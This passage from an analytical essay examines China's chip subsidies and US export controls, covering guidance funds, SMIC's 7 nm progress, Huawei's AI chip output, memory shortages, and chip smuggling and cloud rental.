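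Luong and colleagues found many other problems. Local governments copied one another, and one western province had several funds for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals alone. Auditors reported that funds in Shandong had used nearly 2 billion yuan for purposes such as loans and financial products. In Dalian, 11 of one fund's 15 projects fell short of expectations, and 8 were in litigation when the fund withdrew. The funds were supposed to help young companies, but only about 6 per cent of their investments went to companies at the earliest stage.

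Even so, CSET's researchers warned that the guidance fund model "should not be casually dismissed". Some professionally managed funds were raising and investing large sums, and governments were relaxing rules that had forced funds to invest locally. The researchers thought that guidance funds, despite their faults, were very likely better than giving cash to favoured companies or owning them. They were comparing kinds of Chinese industrial policy, so their judgment doesn't show whether China would have done better with less of it.

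Wei, Ang and Jia brought the figures up to the end of 2021 in their article, which appeared in *The China Quarterly* in 2023. They used a commercial database and interviewed five people who knew the funds well. The main figures from the two studies are similar:

| | Luong and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | Early 2020 | End of 2021 |
| Number of funds | 1,741 | 1,849 |
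| Combined target | 11 trillion yuan | 10.18 trillion yuan |
| Fundraising result | 43 per cent of the money raised | 26 per cent of funds reached their target |

Only 34 per cent of the funds in the database had made an investment, compared with 30 of 36 in an earlier national audit. However, the audit covered a small sample, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the database may miss some investments. Most of the funds that had not reached their targets were still raising money, so they had not necessarily failed.

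Politics explains some of the inactivity. In 2016 the city of Guiyang helped set up a big data fund as part of a plan that the provincial leader, Chen Min'er, had championed. Chen moved to another post in July 2017, and Wei and colleagues found no record that the fund had invested in anything by 2021. They report that new local leaders often neglect a predecessor's fund and start their own, for which they can take credit. But Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. CSET had listed that kind of clean-up as a sign that the system was improving.

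The Big Fund did much better than most on these measures. Its first phase raised more than its target of 120 billion yuan, and Wei and colleagues call it one of the most successful guidance funds. They report a return of 125 per cent between 2014 and 2019, apparently on the 31.3 billion yuan it had put into 19 listed companies. That is less than a quarter of the first phase's money, and listed companies are usually healthier than unlisted ones. The Big Fund's support may also have raised their share prices. A good return also doesn't show that the fund advanced Chinese technology, particularly if it chose safe investments. Still, by the time of the 2022 investigations, the fund had raised its money, invested it and made a profit, which most guidance funds had not.

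Wei and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether a company backed by a guidance fund failed because of corruption, bad judgement or the normal risk of investing in new technology. A fund that took the risks China needed would have some failures even if everyone involved were honest and competent. This caution applies to both sides of the argument.

### Expensive success and failure

If half of a programme's money is lost, the government has to spend twice as much for the same useful investment, and a rich government may decide to do so. Beijing's third phase is so large that if half its money were lost, the remaining 172 billion yuan would still exceed everything the first phase raised. But extra money can't buy a machine that no foreign company may sell to China, so Allen's argument about equipment would still matter even if nobody had stolen anything.

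Leia Wang made a similar distinction in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a 2026 guest essay for Schneider's ChinaTalk. Wang argues that the Chinese system wastes capital and rapidly creates world-leading industries at the same time. One example is electric cars, where Allen had also conceded that waste did not prevent success. Subsidies and tax breaks helped about 500 ventures start between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors had learned to produce so cheaply that they were very competitive abroad, so the closures alone would have been a poor basis for predicting how the industry would do.

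Chips may turn out differently for the reasons Allen gave, but those reasons concern machines and customers, and the embezzlement adds little support for them.

It is also easier to see a failed project than to know what would have happened without subsidies. Reporters could visit HSMC's unfinished buildings, but they could not observe how SMIC would have done without state support. SMIC relied on that support so heavily that it would probably be much smaller without it. Not knowing what would have happened can also make subsidies look better than they are. If the Big Fund mostly made safe bets, private investors might have paid for some of its successes anyway, and Luong and colleagues cite research in which guidance funds drove private money out of established venture capital markets.

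Wasted talent and time are probably more likely to keep China behind than wasted money. HSMC lost several billion yuan of public money, which the state could replace, but it also took up about a year of work by a former TSMC research chief and the engineers who had followed him. In 2016, officials complained to Chinese state media that duplicated guidance funds were causing shortages of managerial talent as well as capital. China is short of experienced chip engineers, so it can't make up for losses like these simply by enlarging the fund. These losses are almost invisible in corruption cases because prosecutors count the money.

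## Has the evidence since 2023 borne the argument out?

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Chinese state media presented as proof that American sanctions had failed. The United States had cut off Huawei, which also designs AI chips, from TSMC's fabs in 2020. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* describes a teardown by TechInsights and Bloomberg News, which found that SMIC had made the phone's main chip at 7 nm. US officials had designed the October 7 controls to push SMIC back to processes older than 14 nm.

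SMIC was using foreign machines, many of them bought legally, and had not needed a Chinese supply chain. In *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by CSIS that October, Allen reported that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 per cent of the types of advanced machine in a 7 nm fab. SMIC's blacklisting in 2020 covered only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any machine fits that description, since a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its 14 nm equipment at the next node. Exporters pointed this out, and between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

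The October 7 controls closed most of that route for American companies, but Dutch and Japanese companies kept selling. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023.

SMIC had no EUV machines, so it printed the finest layers with DUV machines in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips this way too. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce a defect. Allen's sources put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, at roughly 50 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for TSMC in 2017.

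Money can solve the problem of a low yield. Allen calculated that SMIC's planned 7 nm output of 35,000 wafers (the silicon discs that fabs cut into chips) a month would cost $4.2 billion a year at the price Apple had paid TSMC. The third phase of the Big Fund is about eleven times that sum.

Allen conceded that the controls had so far failed to set SMIC back, and that the original aim of holding China at 28 nm might now be out of reach. He mainly blamed the timing, because SMIC had started work on the process by early 2020 and the allies had acted only after it had stocked up on machines. He thought only sudden, China-wide joint restrictions by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, especially on raw materials, had a clear chance of shutting down SMIC's advanced fabs. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* was harsher, arguing that Washington had set the standards themselves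 too loosely to stop China.

The import figures support Allen's explanation, but that explanation narrows his earlier argument that China had to overcome every barrier at once, because SMIC had avoided most of the barriers by acting before they were in place.

### Is SMIC stuck?

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen said that SMIC had been "stuck" at 7 nm for years and might stay there for years more. He thought Chinese chipmakers might have matched or nearly matched the world's best if they could have bought EUV machines.

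Four months later, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres were much more worried than Allen. In *The Lithography Loophole*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, they warned that China was on its way to making huge numbers of advanced chips with DUV machines. The two positions are compatible because Allen was talking about how advanced the chips are, while Fedasiuk and Torres were talking mainly about how many China can make.

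Allen is close to right about the process node. According to a 2026 report on Huawei's chip plans by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase that density by only about 20 per cent. SMIC is also developing a 5 nm process, but Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that it costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent.

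Fedasiuk and Torres have the better case on volume. ASML shipped 129 DUV machines of the relevant type in 2024, and they estimate that about 90 went to China. Each can make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. They reckon that even with multi-patterning and terrible yields, those 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers.

Huawei needs far fewer. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Allen's March 2025 paper, excerpted on SemiWiki, estimated that a wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's AI dies and that about 20 per cent of them work fully. On those figures the number of wafers required is:

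$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{80 \times 0.2} = 100{,}000$$

The estimate of several million wafers is an upper limit, since it assumes that the fabs have all the other machines they need and don't use these lithography machines for older chips. But a twentieth of that many wafers would be enough for Huawei, so a shortage of lithography machines probably isn't what limits the company.

The 20 per cent yield looks like a step backwards from the 50 per cent of 2023, but the dies are very different sizes. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, and yield falls exponentially as the area grows. Allen assumed that a wafer would hold 550 of Huawei's phone chips, so each is about a seventh of the size of an AI die. If defects fall at random, a process that gets 20 per cent of the AI dies right would get this share of the phone chips right:

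$$0.2^{80/550} \approx 0.79$$

So SMIC's yield may have risen from 50 to nearly 80 per cent in less than two years. This is only a rough indication, because both yields come from anonymous industry sources and real defects are not perfectly random.

SMIC still depended on foreign machines as it improved. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, Allen's sources said the company had overcome a bottleneck in expanding 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition machines and other tools.

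### Did the controls make the subsidies work better?

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls gave China's subsidised firms the domestic customers that subsidies had never brought them. For decades, they write, the government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the companies resisted because foreign ones were better. A company that may lose its foreign supplier at any time has a reason to buy the inferior product and help its maker improve it. Allen had accepted in 2022 that a ban on Nvidia's chips could help Chinese chip designers in this way. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell also find the effect in chipmaking equipment.

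Allen's fullest reply is CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from 2024, and he repeated much of it to the Senate. He pointed out that Beijing had wanted to replace foreign machines long before the controls. A 2015 roadmap set targets for the share of equipment made in China and called for Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast before and after the US controls began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

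He also argued that China's progress depends mostly on how difficult a technology is. Washington put no controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a domestic leader in equipment for both solar cells and chips. China's chip equipment has advanced less, in Allen's view, because it is much more complex.

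This comparison refutes the idea that China makes progress only when Washington provokes it. But it can't show whether the controls slowed progress, because Washington chose to control technologies that were hard to replace. Slow progress in them could be due to the difficulty, the controls or both.

Allen's most vivid evidence comes from the memory chipmaker YMTC. Nikkei Asia reported that in 2019 YMTC began a campaign to replace its American suppliers, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, and Allen concluded that it had acted "based on fear of future controls".

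But YMTC had good reason to be afraid. Allen himself dates the change in Chinese attitudes from April 2018, when Washington used an export control to stop sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Washington then blacklisted Huawei in May 2019. YMTC's campaign therefore suggests that export controls can speed up localisation even at companies they don't cover. This supports Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's general point, but it isn't evidence about the effects of the 2022 controls.

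The Big Fund's spending also suggests that Beijing wanted its own chipmaking machines before the ZTE sanctions, but wanted them much more afterwards. The fund's first phase, which began in 2014, put only about 2 per cent of its investments into equipment makers, despite the promises in the 2015 roadmap. By 2021, the equipment maker Naura alone had received $1.3 billion in state support.

Allen's better defence is that determination is not the same as ability, though he agrees that the controls made China more determined. The controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Beijing but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. By 2022 China's determination was "nearly maxed out", so the October 7 controls could add little to it, and they cut off those parts and advice. Allen calls this interpretation of the data plausible rather than proven. If he is right, Washington provoked China in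 2018 and gained little from it until 2022.

Figures for the toolmakers' share of the Chinese market ought to show when localisation sped up, but they disagree badly. Allen's 2023 paper cites Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School, his 2024 paper has CSIS's own calculation and an estimate from the research firm Bernstein, and Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell give later figures:

| Estimate | Period | Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market |
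|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 2020 | 8.5 per cent |
| Fuller | January to October 2022 | 25 per cent |
| CSIS (2024) | 2023 | 9.6 per cent |
| Bernstein | 2023 | 15 per cent |
| Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell | 2024 | 25 per cent |
| Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell | 2025 | 35 per cent |

In Fuller's figures, the share tripled before the October 7 controls could have had any effect, but in the other figures most of the growth came later. The sources presumably count different things, so combining their numbers into a single trend would be a mistake.

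Stockpiling also distorts the market shares. Chinese fabs rushed to buy foreign machines in 2023, which lowered the Chinese toolmakers' share even if their sales were growing. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, expected those purchases to fall. Some of the rise in the Chinese toolmakers' share in 2025 may be due to the end of the rush.

Both sides agree that Chinese toolmakers mainly sell machines for older chips. Their share in etching and deposition has reached 40 per cent, but they remain far behind in lithography. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell cite reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, using parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be of practical use until after 2030.

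Allen argued that relaxing the controls would not slow China down. He asked the senators to imagine that the United States sold China nuclear submarines, and said China would buy them, copy them and go on funding its own. The analogy fits the Chinese state, the only Chinese buyer of submarines, better than it fits the commercial companies that buy chips and chipmaking equipment. Those companies preferred foreign products for decades despite their government's wishes.

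### China's shortage of AI chips

The October 7 controls were meant to limit Chinese AI, and the size of China's data centres is the clearest sign that they have. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and inferred which of Huawei's Ascend AI chips would have filled it from what Huawei was selling at the time.

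Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

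China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, over 40 per cent of the American total of 56. The much larger gap at Horinger must therefore come mainly from the chips.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full report forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million far more powerful ones. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of one model, but their combined output is far too small to make up the difference.

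Memory is now the tightest limit. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another beside the logic die. China has only begun to make it in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch estimates that:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make;
- 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

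Chinese firms had built up a stock of more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before Washington restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. SMIC could probably make more logic dies, but they are of limited use without the memory. This is the kind of trouble we would expect if Allen's all-at-once argument is right.

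Allen's worry about customers has held up less well. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has more demand at home than it can meet. But these domestic buyers are not the demanding foreign customers that Allen's export discipline relies on. Many can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so officials can't tell from their orders whether Huawei's chips are any good.

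Chinese AI companies have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

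Serving a finished model to users is easier than training one, because it doesn't require thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported. Chinese chips may be catching up in training as well. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

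The chip shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the global frontier of AI models, with the recent GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among its striking releases. Fedasiuk and Torres think the shortage hurts Chinese companies more when they try to serve users worldwide.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese companies also train models on foreign chips, so a good Chinese model is poor evidence that the chip subsidies have worked. Even Horinger gives an inflated picture of what China can make for itself, because most of Horinger's chips are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

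Some foreign chips reach China illegally. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Allen warned in 2023 that the Commerce Department might not be able to identify shell companies as fast as Huawei, SMIC and their partners could create them. He was writing about chipmaking equipment, but the same understaffed department has to police AI chips. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), he set two conditions for the controls to succeed: stopping large-scale chip smuggling and preventing Huawei and SMIC from providing a viable alternative.

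*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Estimates of China's compute that count only the chips inside the country may therefore be much too low.

Washington has also allowed some sales. The Trump administration went beyond the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had designed for China and approved exports of the more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s unless absolutely necessary. It seems willing to accept weaker AI for a while to give its own chipmakers customers.

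All this makes the controls look less effective than they would be if Washington enforced them fully, and makes China's own chip industry look stronger than it is. Chinese companies still complain of a shortage despite the leaks, which suggests the controls do hold them back.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to close the rental route, effective three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The limit is low, roughly the computing power of 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion.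 Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule cannot have had much effect on Chinese AI by early December.
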